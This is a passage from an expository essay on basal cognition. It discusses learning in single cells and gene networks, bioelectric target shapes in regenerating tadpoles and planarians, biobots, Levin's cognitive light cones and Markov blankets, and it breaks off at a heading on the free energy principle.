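In 1906 Jennings reported that a related species, *Stentor roeseli*, escalates its response to repeated irritation, whereas habituation weakens a response. When he repeatedly squirted it with a fine red powder, it bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that drive water towards its mouth), then contracted, and finally detached from its anchor and swam away. In 1967 the psychologists Reynierse and Walsh reported that they could not reproduce this sequence, but they had used *S. coeruleus*, which swims away much more readily. Specialists nevertheless came to discount Jennings's report.

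Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the right species. Jennings's powder rarely had any effect, so they used plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a toxic preservative. Few cells went through the full sequence in the 57 filmed experiments, but all 44 cells that detached had contracted first. In the 44 cases where a cell both contracted and showed a milder response (bending or changing the ciliary beat), the milder response came first 40 times. A random order would give an average of 22, with a standard deviation of √44/2, or about 3.3, so the result is 5.4 standard deviations above chance.

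Contraction was more common overall than the milder responses, so frequency alone does not explain why the milder responses came first. The controls are weaker, because Dexter and colleagues did not watch each cell for a fixed time before stimulating it, and they timed the pulses according to what the cell was doing. They also acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to azide building up in the water. In that case, a cell could escalate because the stimulus was getting stronger, even if its response to a constant stimulus had not changed. Two cells that received the same pulse responded differently, which is mild evidence against this explanation.

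The final choice, between contracting again and letting go, followed a simple rule. If a cell detaches with probability *p* after each contraction, the proportion still attached after *k* contractions is

(1 − p)ᵏ

The observed proportion fell exponentially at a rate of 0.689 per contraction, so *p* = 1 − e^(−0.689), or about 0.50. A cell that had contracted five times was no more likely to let go next than one that had contracted once. The behaviour is flexible, but at this step the cells showed no sign of remembering how often they had contracted. The evidence for an internal change comes from the earlier shift from mild responses to contraction, but that is also the step where azide build-up is hardest to rule out as the cause.

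### The spacing effect in kidney cells

People remember more from several short study sessions than from one long one, and this spacing effect occurs across the animal kingdom. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, looked for it in cultured human cells. In neurons, a protein called CREB helps form long-term memories by switching on certain genes. Most other cells have CREB too, so Kukushkin and colleagues engineered cells to produce a short-lived firefly enzyme whenever CREB was active. They then used drugs to trigger the chemical signals that activate CREB.

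Some cells received four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, and others received the same total exposure in a single twelve-minute pulse. A day later, the spaced pulses had produced significantly more of the enzyme. The enzyme also declined more slowly after repeated pulses. With two drugs together, four pulses gave about 1.4 times as much enzyme as one pulse after four hours, but 2.8 times as much after a day. With one of the drugs alone, enzyme levels after a day were 29 per cent above those in untreated cells for a single pulse and 391 per cent above for four pulses. When CREB was blocked, spaced pulses no longer produced more of the enzyme than a single pulse.

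The first cells came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of developing nerve tissue, so Kukushkin and colleagues repeated the main comparison in kidney cells. The result held in eight independent experiments. The researchers did not assign treatments at random, and the people timing the pulses by hand knew which treatment each dish was receiving, though the size of the differences makes this less worrying.

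Kukushkin told PsyPost that this is literally memory, not a metaphor, because it is the same process with the same evolutionary roots and the same use. The shared process and roots are well supported, since the cells used signals that neurons also use. The shared use is more doubtful. The drugs bypassed the cells' normal receptors, and the experimenters had added the enzyme to give a reading. Nobody has yet shown that a kidney cell in the body does anything useful with a record of spaced pulses.

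### The dispute over associative learning

It is much less certain whether a single cell can learn that one event predicts another. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into dishes of *Paramecium aurelia*, which feeds on them. The cells later gathered on a clean wire more than untrained cells did. D. D. Jensen objected that bacteria from the wire had probably stayed in the water, so the cells were just going to the food. Gelber replied with further experiments, but Samuel Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, told The Scientist that the criticism persisted because it fit what people already believed about single cells.

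A later experiment with better controls paired a tone with an electric shock. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* reports that paramecia came to respond to the tone alone and kept doing so for at least 24 hours. They stopped if the tone kept coming without the shock, and they could relearn the connection. They also seemed to distinguish tones of 300 and 500 hertz. Control cells received the same number of tones and shocks at independent, random times, which makes sensitisation an unlikely explanation. But other attempts to use shocks or heat to condition ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, failed.

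Loy and colleagues judge the evidence for associative learning in single cells to be limited and partly unreplicated in *Where Association Ends* (2021), a review that also covers invertebrates and plants. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues defend that evidence in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), arguing that scientists dismissed positive results too readily and that the objections to Gelber's work should be re-examined.

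The work on *Stentor roeseli* is a useful precedent for them. Jeremy Gunawardena, an author of both papers, had seen that a famous failure to replicate used the wrong species. Even with the right species, he and his colleagues nearly failed because Jennings's powder had so little effect. A negative result from a difficult organism is therefore weak evidence. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any failure, so it can't replace a successful replication of Gelber's result or the tone experiment.

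In a 2026 preprint, which Refractor describes, Gershman and his colleagues report giving *Stentor coeruleus* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one. Gershman concludes that single cells can carry out "non-trivial learning algorithms" and that associative learning may have arisen before brains. Here too, sensitisation is the main alternative explanation, because strong taps could make a cell more responsive to every tap. The best comparison is with cells that receive the same taps unpaired. Automated tapping should make this experiment easier for other laboratories to repeat than Gelber's, which used wires.

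### Conditioning in gene-network models

Researchers can run the same test on a computer model. A gene network is a set of genes whose products switch one another on and off, and a very small one can pass a basic test of Pavlovian conditioning. Suppose that a signal *U* always triggers a response *R*, while another signal, *N*, has no effect at first. Add a gene *M* that switches on when *N* and *U* arrive together and then keeps itself on:

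M (next) = M or (N and U)

R = U or (N and M)

Before training, *N* alone does not trigger the response. After being paired with *U* once, it does, as the bell did for Pavlov's dogs. Giving *N* and *U* separately never has this effect, so the network also passes the control for sensitisation.

In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory*, Biswas, Manicka, Hoel and Levin (2021) looked for such behaviour in existing models of real biological networks. They briefly stimulated some genes in each model and checked whether others responded differently afterwards. They found several kinds of memory, including Pavlovian conditioning. The training moved the network into a different stable state, much as a brief push can leave a cell at a different voltage. The connections between the genes did not change.

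Supporters of continuity find this encouraging. If ordinary gene networks can learn by the test that psychologists apply to dogs, evolution had the raw material for learning long before neurons existed. It would then seem prejudiced to refuse to call this learning only because no animal is involved. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Cognition spaces* that memory, a key component of cognition, is possible in small molecular networks, even without a cell.

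Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same result. They argue that the gene *M* is just a latch, like a light switch that stays where someone leaves it. If a latch can pass a test for conditioning, passing shows very little, and a paramecium that passes might contain nothing more interesting. The problem extends beyond conditioning. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the spacing effect, and *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* reproduces the slime mould's habituation in a model.

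The sceptics are right that passing one test means little, which is a reason to use stricter tests. One is to present *N* repeatedly without *U*. The latch fails this test because *M* never switches off, but the paramecia in the tone experiment did unlearn the connection. Faster relearning in *Stentor* is a similarly strict test of habituation, since a single draining quantity is not enough to explain it. The networks that Biswas and colleagues identified still need testing in living cells, because a model shows only what its equations allow.

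Cognition could still occur without neurons even if single cells turn out to be incapable of associative learning, at least under Lyon's definition. The habituation experiments are good evidence that *Stentor* and *Physarum* meet that definition, and that they use memory to do so. Someone who thinks cognition requires learning that one event predicts another has reason to withhold judgment until an independent laboratory reproduces one of the pairing experiments.

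## Anatomical goals in embryos and regenerating animals

Cutting a planarian in two separates neighbouring cells. Those in the head fragment help build a new tail, and those in the tail fragment help build a new head. The cells have the same genes and come from almost the same place, so what they build must depend on what the rest of their fragment still has.

Levin infers that a tissue can pursue a target shape that none of its cells contains. A soap bubble also has a shape that none of its molecules contains, and it becomes round again after a gentle poke, but only by settling into equilibrium. For a target shape to be a goal in the cybernetic sense, the cells must together register how the body differs from it and act to reduce the difference. Experimenters have therefore disturbed growing bodies in ways that do not occur in normal development, to see whether the bodies still reach the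 usual shape.

### Tadpoles that correct their faces

In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) interfered with a pump that pushes hydrogen ions across the cell membranes of African clawed frog (*Xenopus laevis*) embryos. This altered membrane voltage, acidity and gene activity, and the embryos became tadpoles with many kinds of facial defect. The researchers measured the shapes and positions of the facial organs as the tadpoles grew, and found that some defects disappeared before metamorphosis.

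The corrections suggest that an organ's movement during development depends partly on its position relative to the rest of the face. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, an organ that started in the wrong place would also finish in the wrong place.

Kelly McLaughlin's group, also at Tufts, looked for the same ability after other kinds of damage. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, used four treatments and scored the cartilage that supports the face at several stages before metamorphosis. The table compares stages 45 and 49:

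| Treatment | Cartilage at stage 45 | Cartilage at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | Over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Blocking a gene needed for cartilage | About 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | At least 90% severely malformed | At least 90% severely malformed |

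In the thioridazine group, the angle between the nostrils and the midline was at first more than 10 degrees from normal, but later less than 3. But a tadpole could correct one misshapen eye and not the other. ICI 118,551 left some tadpoles without parts of their facial cartilage, and they did not grow these parts later. The tadpoles could reshape existing cartilage but apparently could not replace missing parts.

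Tadpoles do not correct every defect, however, even when the parts are there. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed embryos to ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, and the resulting defects persisted or got worse. Eyes that had a normal shape at stage 45 were abnormal by stage 49, and one of the jaw cartilages deteriorated in every animal.

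A defender of target shapes could reply that ivermectin opens chloride channels, so it may have changed the voltage pattern and with it the target. This is possible, but it needs support from voltage measurements in those tadpoles. Without them, any failure to correct a defect could count as success in reaching some other target. The successes could also have a more ordinary explanation. Jones and colleagues point out that neighbouring cartilages may push on one another as they grow, and such forces might restore a normal layout even if nothing compares the whole face with a target.

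### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Octanol is a chemical that closes gap junctions. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off planarians from a single clone of *Dugesia japonica* and kept the trunks in octanol for three days, then in plain spring water. Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent of 593 trunks had grown a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes. Octanol leaves a worm's tissues within a day, but when they later cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again.

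Durant and colleagues also recut the drug-treated worms that looked normal, in plain water and up to eight weeks after the first operation, and 23 per cent of 155 grew two heads. They call such worms "cryptic" because the change is invisible until someone cuts them. Chance mutants or poor care are unlikely explanations. In *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* (2017), a reply to critics of a different experiment, Levin's group grants that a two-headed worm could form spontaneously but calls this extremely rare.

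The cryptic worms seem to have carried the full effect of the drug. If each had the original 25 per cent chance of growing two heads, one would expect about 39 two-headed worms out of 155, with a standard deviation of √(155 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 5.4. The actual number was about 36. Two-headed worms never went back to one head by themselves, so the proportion of a cryptic line that still has one head after *n* cuts should be roughly

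(3/4)ⁿ

which is 42 per cent after three cuts. Chance also seems to act on each fragment separately, since two neighbouring pieces of the same worm can turn out differently.

Durant and colleagues then compared cryptic worms with ordinary ones. The cryptic worms had normal head and tail tissues, a normal distribution of dividing stem cells, and normal activity in several genes that mark the two ends. But their membrane voltage, measured with a dye, was different. An ordinary worm's cells are more depolarised at the head than at the tail. Cryptic worms had a second depolarised region at the tail end, as though a head were already there.

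To test whether the voltage mattered, Durant and colleagues recut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises planarian tissue by blocking an ion pump. Of 102 worms, 34 per cent grew back with one head, and these stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls kept two heads. When the researchers gave the drug to cryptic worms, only 1 per cent grew a second head.

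### Heads that tolerate barium

Unlike octanol, which changed the anatomy, barium leads planarians to rebuild the usual head with cells that work differently. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, suggest that barium destroys the original head by overexciting its cells. When they blocked chloride or calcium channels, worms kept their heads through a first exposure. Blocking a different channel, TRPM, made heads that had already adapted lose their tolerance to barium.

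The recovery is good evidence of competency, because the cells' usual way of running a head no longer works. It doesn't show whether the cells find a specific solution or rely on a general stress response.

In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) returned to this question with individual worms because the earlier study had pooled them. They kept 50 worms individually in barium solution and 35 in plain water. Some of the worms in barium died, but most lost their heads and regrew them. After 23 days, they compared gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with that in six intact worms from plain water. Of about 39,700 genes, 69 were more active in the barium group and 63 were less active.

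Regrowing a head could itself change gene activity, so Kapsetaki and colleagues also examined six worms that had recently regrown from tail pieces in plain water. The activity of 1,853 genes differed between these worms and the intact worms, far more than in the barium group. The genes that changed in the barium group included ion channel and pump genes, which fits a specific solution, and immune genes, which fits a general stress response. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they sampled only worms that had already succeeded. Sampling worms every day or two as the head regrows would show whether their cells try several solutions first.

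### Evidence from other laboratories

Levin's laboratory carried out the first tadpole study, the two-headed worm experiments and both barium studies. McLaughlin's group, at the same Tufts research centre, confirmed that tadpoles can correct their faces but found that they sometimes can't. Pinet and colleagues also cite an unrelated study of ordinary tadpoles, in which differences in facial cartilage shape shrank before metamorphosis. This result is consistent with a process of correction but doesn't identify one.

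Researchers in other labs have mainly supported the broader claim that electricity affects which end of a planarian grows a head. Gordon Marsh and H. W. Beams reported in 1947 that an external electric field could control the polarity of a regenerating fragment. In *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms* (2019), Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues at Aberdeen applied a field to trunk fragments for one hour. When the field opposed the worm's own voltage gradient, the regenerating fragments took eight days to all have eyes, compared with six for the controls. Some fragments grew eyes in the wrong places. But only 60 per cent of the fragments in the opposing field survived, against 93 per cent of the others, so injury may explain part of the delay.

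The Aberdeen experiment didn't test whether a brief treatment changes what a worm builds months later. No independent group appears to have replicated the cryptic-worm results yet, which is a serious gap because the argument for a stored goal depends on them more than on any others.

### The argument for a stored goal

Levin regards the bioelectric pattern as a memory of the shape to build. One can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

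1. The pattern can differ from the body's present anatomy.
2. It predicts what the body will build after an injury.
3. Changing the pattern changes what the body builds.
4. Growth stops when the body reaches the shape that the pattern specifies.
5. Therefore, the pattern is a stored goal.

A cryptic worm has one head but a head-like voltage at both ends, so its voltage pattern differs from its anatomy. The dye reaches only about the outermost 50 micrometres of the worm, so the voltage of deeper tissue is unknown.

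The evidence that voltage predicts how many heads a cryptic worm will grow is weaker. Durant and colleagues concentrated on the voltages of cryptic worms that went on to grow two heads, and did not show that the voltages of siblings that regrew one head were any different. So a voltage reading may be enough to identify a cryptic worm but not to predict how many heads it will grow. Cryptic worms grow two heads only one time in four, so it would be strange to say that they have the goal of doing so.

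In Durant and colleagues' own model, a signal travels from the front of the worm to the back and continually favours the normal shape. The depolarised tail of a cryptic worm blocks this signal, so head formation and tail formation compete at random after a cut. This suggests another description, in which the cryptic worm has lost its memory of a one-headed body without acquiring a memory of a two-headed one.

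The claim that changing the voltage pattern changes the outcome has the best support. SCH-28080 made two-headed worms normal, and *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that it can leave ordinary fragments with no head. Ivermectin has the opposite effect, depolarising the tissue in water with enough chloride and causing fragments to grow two heads. The two drugs act on different proteins, and both produce the result expected from their effect on voltage, so a side effect is a less likely explanation. But voltage is not the only influence, because drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine or acetylcholine can also produce headless and two-headed worms.

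It is much less clear why growth stops. Durant and colleagues define a worm's "target morphology" as the anatomy that ends regrowth once the worm reaches it, but this definition doesn't show that anything compares the body with a target. *Collective intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that researchers have very little understanding of how cells stop growing when a head has the right shape. The cryptic worms are also hard to explain, because if such a worm has the goal of growing two heads, its body is already wrong, yet it does nothing until someone cuts it. A defender can reply that injury switches the correction on, just as a thermostat does nothing until someone turns on the heating. This is reasonable, but researchers still need to find the mechanism by which injury does this.

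Another species provides better evidence that a worm can correct its shape without a new injury. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015) describes *Girardia dorotocephala* worms that regrew their heads after a brief exposure to octanol. Some of the new heads resembled those of three other planarian species, including in the shape of the brain. Over the next few weeks, the heads changed back to the normal *Girardia* shape, as one would expect if the worms had a target shape. The target was evidently the original one, so in this case octanol had disrupted regeneration without changing the target.

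### A switch with stable states

Durant and colleagues describe the voltage pattern as a "bistable" switch, meaning one with two stable states. A sceptic can say that this is all it is. Let *x* stand for the voltage at the worm's rear end, with positive values for a head-like state and negative values for a tail-like one. A simple equation for a switch is

dx/dt = x − x³

If nothing disturbs it, *x* settles at either −1 or +1. Suppose octanol pushes *x* from −1 to slightly above zero. Once the drug has gone, *x* continues to +1 and stays there, so a brief exposure has a permanent effect even though nothing in the equation compares the body with a target. If the push leaves *x* very close to zero, tiny random differences determine which way it goes, and members of the same clone end up with different bodies. The worms have three lasting conditions (normal, cryptic and two-headed), so a realistic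 version needs a third stable state, which is easy to add.

The two readings are closer than they first appear. The baseline in *E. coli* is also just a balance between reaction rates, yet it works as a set point. A stable voltage pattern could likewise be how a tissue stores a target. The readings disagree about what happens during growth. If the tissue has a goal, something must keep measuring how far the body is from it. If the pattern is only a switch, it starts the formation of a head or a tail, which then follows local rules until it is complete.

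The best way to decide would be to look for an error signal, a quantity that rises when a part is missing and falls as it regrows. An experimenter who found one could keep it high without changing the voltage pattern. Growth should then continue past the normal stopping point, as a heater keeps running in a warm room if someone holds ice against the thermostat's sensor. If growth stopped on time anyway, that signal could not be what stops it, and repeated failures would favour the switch.

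*Collective intelligence* describes another possible test, in which researchers would replace half of a planarian's stem cells with those of another species and then cut off its head. The new head might match one species, fall in between, or keep changing as each set of cells remodels it. No existing model predicts which. Endless remodelling would be hard to explain with a simple switch and would suggest that each set of cells works towards its own species' shape. An intermediate head would be little evidence either way, because local rules could produce it as easily as a shared target could.

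### Bodies that natural selection never shaped

Frogs and flatworms may have evolved the ability to correct their faces and heads. Biobots let researchers ask whether cells also have a target shape when they form a body that has never existed.

Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues made the first xenobots in 2020 by sculpting *Xenopus* cells into forms that a computer program had designed. A year later, Blackiston and colleagues found that sculpting was unnecessary. They took frog embryo tissue that would normally become skin and left it alone. Within days it formed a ball and grew cilia, which it used to swim. When they cut a xenobot deeply, it closed the wound and recovered its shape.

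Anthrobots, which Gizem Gumuskaya and colleagues reported in 2023, grow from single cells of the adult human windpipe and also swim with cilia. Clusters of them placed on a scratch in a layer of neurons led the neurons to grow back across the gap. In 2026, Haleh Fotowat and colleagues reported neurobots, which are frog biobots implanted with cells that become neurons. The neurons formed networks, and neurobots tended to be longer and move in more complex ways than biobots without neurons.

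The cells can evidently build bodies that their ancestors never had, but this doesn't show that the bodies are goals. Cells that stick together tend to round up, much as a droplet does, so a spherical xenobot that closes a cut may simply be settling into equilibrium. A better experiment would be to cut an irregularly shaped biobot and see whether it recovers its original shape or just becomes rounder. Neurobots would be good subjects because they are longer.

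### Adams's demands on a cognitive state

Even if a flatworm's tissues have a target shape, the philosopher Fred Adams would deny that this amounts to cognition. In "Cognition Wars" (2018) he argued that plants and bacteria process information without thinking. A cognitive state, in his view, must represent something under a particular aspect, as a person can think of a glass as containing water without thinking of it as containing H₂O. It must also be able to misrepresent things, as a false belief does, whereas smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

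The bioelectric pattern arguably represents a future body, since it guides building before that body exists, but it seems to contain little detail. Durant and colleagues think that voltage acts before the gene networks that build a head, so a depolarised region is probably more like a label for where a head should go than a plan of the head.

It is hard to see how the pattern could represent a head in one way rather than another. In an ordinary worm, the depolarised end has a head, lacks a tail and is the front of the animal. An experimenter would have to separate these properties and show that the cells respond to one in particular. The *Girardia* worms show that a head's shape can vary while its position stays the same, but shape and position are features of the body, not ways in which the pattern represents it.

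The mismatch between the cryptic worm's pattern and its body can't prove both that the pattern is a goal and that it misrepresents the body. If the pattern is a goal, the mismatch only means that the worm hasn't reached it. A person in London who wants to be in Paris isn't mistaken about where she is. If the pattern instead describes the present body, it is false and isn't a goal.

Calling the two-headed target itself a mistake because selection favoured ancestors that built one head relies on the selected-effects account. Levin does not adopt that account, and it implies that a xenobot could never have the wrong shape. The signal in Durant and colleagues' model is a more promising candidate for something that can be in error. When octanol interrupts it, cells at the rear wound may build a head even though one is already growing at the front. If researchers found such a signal, it could give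 a false reading, as a thermostat's sensor does above a candle. Adams would presumably answer that a false reading is not evidence of thought, since a thermostat can give one too.

Levin rejects the demand for a dividing line. He sees only a difference of degree between a system that knows something and one that "knows" it, and he advises scientists to drop the quotation marks. He judges a system with a set point by whether an investigator can read and rewrite the target without managing the steps towards it. The flatworms partly meet this standard, since SCH-28080 led a third of the two-headed worms to grow a tail again without anyone directing their cells. But this is a standard for having a goal, and Adams's demands are about thought, so one can consistently accept that a flatworm's tissues have a target shape and deny that they think about it.

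## Where an agent ends: cognitive light cones and Markov blankets

A flatworm has a skin, so a biologist looking for its target shape knows which tissues to study. Other candidates for agency, such as ant colonies, have no obvious edge. A colony spreads over the forest floor, and its members come and go. To treat it as an agent, one needs to know what its parts are and how far its goals reach. An agent's goals can reach far beyond its parts. A woman who campaigns to protect the Amazon, for example, has a goal that covers much of a continent.

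Levin proposes the "cognitive light cone" to describe how far an agent's goals reach. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use a statistical boundary, the Markov blanket, to separate an agent from its surroundings. They all intend these ideas to apply at any scale.

### Levin's definition of a self

Levin defines a self as the set of parts that work together towards a particular goal state. A thermostat's sensor, switch and heater form a very small self, because none of them could hold a room's temperature steady alone. In 2022 Levin added that a self has memories that combine the separate experiences of its parts, and that it is what one rewards or punishes for what those parts do. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, for example, the cells in its paw touch the lever and the cells in its gut receive the food, but only the whole rat connects the two.

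The cognitive light cone is the largest region of space and time whose events a system can measure and tries to regulate. Levin draws it with time on the vertical axis and the three dimensions of space compressed into the horizontal axis. The agent is at the centre, with past events it may remember below it and future events it may anticipate above it.

His main examples are a tick, a dog and a human. A tick senses and acts on its immediate surroundings, with little memory or foresight, so its cone is tiny. A dog remembers a good deal but cannot care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People can remember events from most of a century, plan decades ahead and try to change the whole planet. Levin thinks they are the only known agents that can foresee their own deaths, and so may put other goals ahead of survival.

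The term "cognitive light cone" comes from relativity, where a light cone contains the events that light could reach from a given point and those from which light could have reached it. That cone has its tip at the present and widens into the past and the future. Levin's shape is widest at the present and narrows in both directions, because memory and prediction become less reliable further from the present. The comparison is loose, but both shapes mark a limit beyond which events are out of reach.

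Under this definition, the same living matter can support many selves. A swarm, its animals, their organs and their cells can each have a cone. Levin suggests that we can influence each one separately because they respond to different rewards. A person's cone can also change from hour to hour. Levin gives the example of someone who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the key from a "midnight self" that cares less about long-term health.

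The cones of smaller selves do not necessarily fit inside those of larger ones. A liver cell tries to regulate its own calcium, which the person it belongs to does not try to do, even though her goals may extend across the planet. A cone shows how far an agent's goals extend in space and time, but not which of the many things happening in that region the agent cares about.

### Sensing, acting and caring

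Levin's 2019 definition combines what a system can sense with what it tries to change. By 2022 he was explicit that distances on the diagram represent the size of a system's goals, not how far it can sense or act.

Suppose a thousand buoys across the world's oceans send temperature readings to a controller, which heats or cools one tank of water in a laboratory to match the average. The controller senses events all over the planet, but it affects only the tank and has a single trivial set point. Its cone is tiny under either version of the definition, because it doesn't try to regulate the oceans.

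Suppose the controller instead keeps the buoys' average battery charge at 80 per cent by switching their solar chargers on and off. It senses and acts across the planet, and its goal also covers the planet, because the average depends on every buoy. Ranking agents by spatial extent alone would place this controller above a dog, even though its goal is as simple as a thermostat's.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, avoid this result by giving the cone more dimensions. Besides extent in space and time, these include the complexity of a goal and the variety of means for reaching it. An agent can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. A honey bee, for example, navigates over long distances but may have little grasp of the past or future.

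This is more realistic, but cones no longer rank all agents in a single order. One agent clearly exceeds another only if it reaches further on every dimension. The battery controller has a greater spatial reach than a dog but has no memory or foresight, so neither exceeds the other.

The tank is also a counterexample to Levin's rule of thumb for telling choices from mere mechanism. He suggests that the more an outcome depends on events far away in space and time, the more useful it is to treat it as a choice. The tank's temperature depends on every ocean, but supposing that the controller chose it would not help anyone predict it.

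Time is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a charity has kept a lighthouse lit since 1700. Its archives go back three centuries, but its trustees check only the lamp and the year's accounts. By correcting each fault as it appears, successive trustees can keep the lamp lit for centuries without planning more than a year ahead. The charity shows a longer horizon only if its trustees act now to prevent a distant failure, perhaps by saving for a sea wall that the cliff will need in fifty years.

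Levin's figures for the body are ambiguous in the same way. He gives healthy tissues a time horizon of decades because their repairs can maintain a body for up to about a century, and he describes cancer as a collapse of that horizon. But tissues could maintain a body for a century even if each repair corrected only that day's damage.

An agent can also care about things it cannot affect. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, separates a "care" cone from a "physical" cone. The physical cone contains the states an agent could reach, while the care cone may contain states too distant to interact with the agent. The paper's main example of care on a vast scale is the Bodhisattva's vow to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient life.

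This distinction is useful, but unless caring requires effort, an agent could have a large cone just by wishing. Doctor and colleagues describe caring as spending energy to achieve something despite obstacles. This excludes idle wishes, so a child who wishes the dinosaurs had survived does not have a cone that reaches back 66 million years. It is less clear how an agent could spend energy on a state it can't interact with, except by trying in vain.

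Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, objects that Levin leaves the notion of a goal state "relatively vague". She proposes counting only goals that the agent's continued existence depends on, such as survival and possibly reproduction. A part then belongs to the agent if its control processes ultimately serve the persistence of the whole. This test excludes the battery controller, at least if it has its own power supply, and gives a better reason for treating a body's cells as parts of one agent. It also excludes many of the goals that make human cones so large, such as protecting the Amazon, which need not help the campaigner survive. Mann's proposal is therefore more useful for deciding what belongs to an agent than for deciding how far its goals reach.

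### Whether anyone has measured a light cone

Levin calls his diagrams semi-quantitative, and the published examples are estimates. The 2019 paper puts the limit of a dog's concern at two weeks in one passage and less than a month in another, while Doctor and colleagues mention two months and 100 miles. These claims are compatible, but none comes from an experiment. Levin proposed future work to fill in the diagrams with data from real organisms, but nobody appears to have measured a whole cone in a living thing.

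The nearest attempt is a computer simulation. In *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, Shreesha and Levin (2024) modelled an embryo as a grid of 30 by 30 cells that had to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. Cells in the wrong place were "stressed" and moved by swapping places with others, but correctly placed cells normally blocked their way. In one version, a blocked cell could share its stress with its neighbours, which then let it through.

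Shreesha and Levin recorded the greatest distance at which a moving cell dislodged another. When cells shared stress, this distance was 30 units at the first step and fell to zero by step 85. The grid is about 41 units from corner to corner, so a cell could at first disturb others across most of the embryo. Without stress sharing, the distance began at 5 units and reached zero by step 10. Shreesha and Levin concluded that sharing stress enlarges the light cone.

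But this measures a cell's effects, and a cell can knock another out of place 30 units away without having any goal concerning it, just as a falling tree has no goal concerning what it hits. The cone grew much less when measured by what could stress a cell, because a blocked cell passed its stress only to its immediate neighbours. The comparison also used only one simulated embryo in each condition.

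Shreesha and Levin also concluded from the same simulation that an outside observer could not infer an embryo's target pattern from its stress alone. They compared maps of the stressed cells with the target pattern, using a score on which 1 meant an exact match and random maps scored about 0.5. The score rose from 0.53 to about 0.6 for an embryo building a thumbs-up sign, but fell from about 0.47 to 0.25 for one building a smiling face.

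Intervening is a better way to find the target. An observer could scramble the finished embryo and watch which pattern it restores. The same kind of test could find the edge of an animal's cognitive light cone. An experimenter would change something at a known distance, or arrange for it to change after a known delay, and see whether the animal acts to correct or prevent the change. Repeating this at greater distances and delays would show how far its efforts extend in space and time.

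An action's distant results alone would not show that the agent has a distant goal. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is preparing for winter months in advance, but it may only be following an inherited rule. An experimenter would need to show that the squirrel changes how much food it stores when it has reason to expect a harsher or milder winter.

### Markov blankets

Even a perfectly measured cone would leave open which things are parts of the agent. The Markov blanket offers a test that needs no prior knowledge of the agent's goals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent:

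p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The vertical bar means "given". If we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside, and vice versa. The two sides can still influence each other, but only through the blanket.

A very simplified bacterium illustrates this. Each arrow points from a cause to its effect:

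food → receptor → signal → swimming ← current

Consider the first three variables. Food is present half the time. The receptor responds 90 per cent of the time when there is food and 10 per cent of the time when there is none. The signal inside the cell is on 80 per cent of the time when the receptor responds and 20 per cent of the time when it does not. If we don't know the receptor's state, news about food changes what we should expect inside the cell:

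P(signal on | food) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(signal on | no food) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The receptor is the blanket for these three variables. Once we know that it has responded, the probability that the signal is on is 0.8, whether or not there is food. The probability that food is present is then 0.9, and the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, as the condition requires.

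At the other end of the chain, suppose the cell moves if the signal is on, if a current is flowing, or both. The signal and the current are independent, and each is on half the time. If we know only that the cell has moved, the probability that the signal is on is 2/3. If we then learn that there is no current, the signal must be on. So once we know the cell has moved, what we can infer about the signal inside it depends on the current. The blanket around the signal therefore has to include the current, even though the current is in the water outside the cell.

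A modeller can avoid this by replacing the cell's movement with the rotation of its flagella, the tail-like filaments that propel it. If the current doesn't affect the rotation, the current is no longer part of the blanket, which then lies at the cell's surface. Friston and his colleagues prefer models of this kind. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In the bacterium, the receptor is a sensory state and the rotation is an active one.

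### The free energy principle

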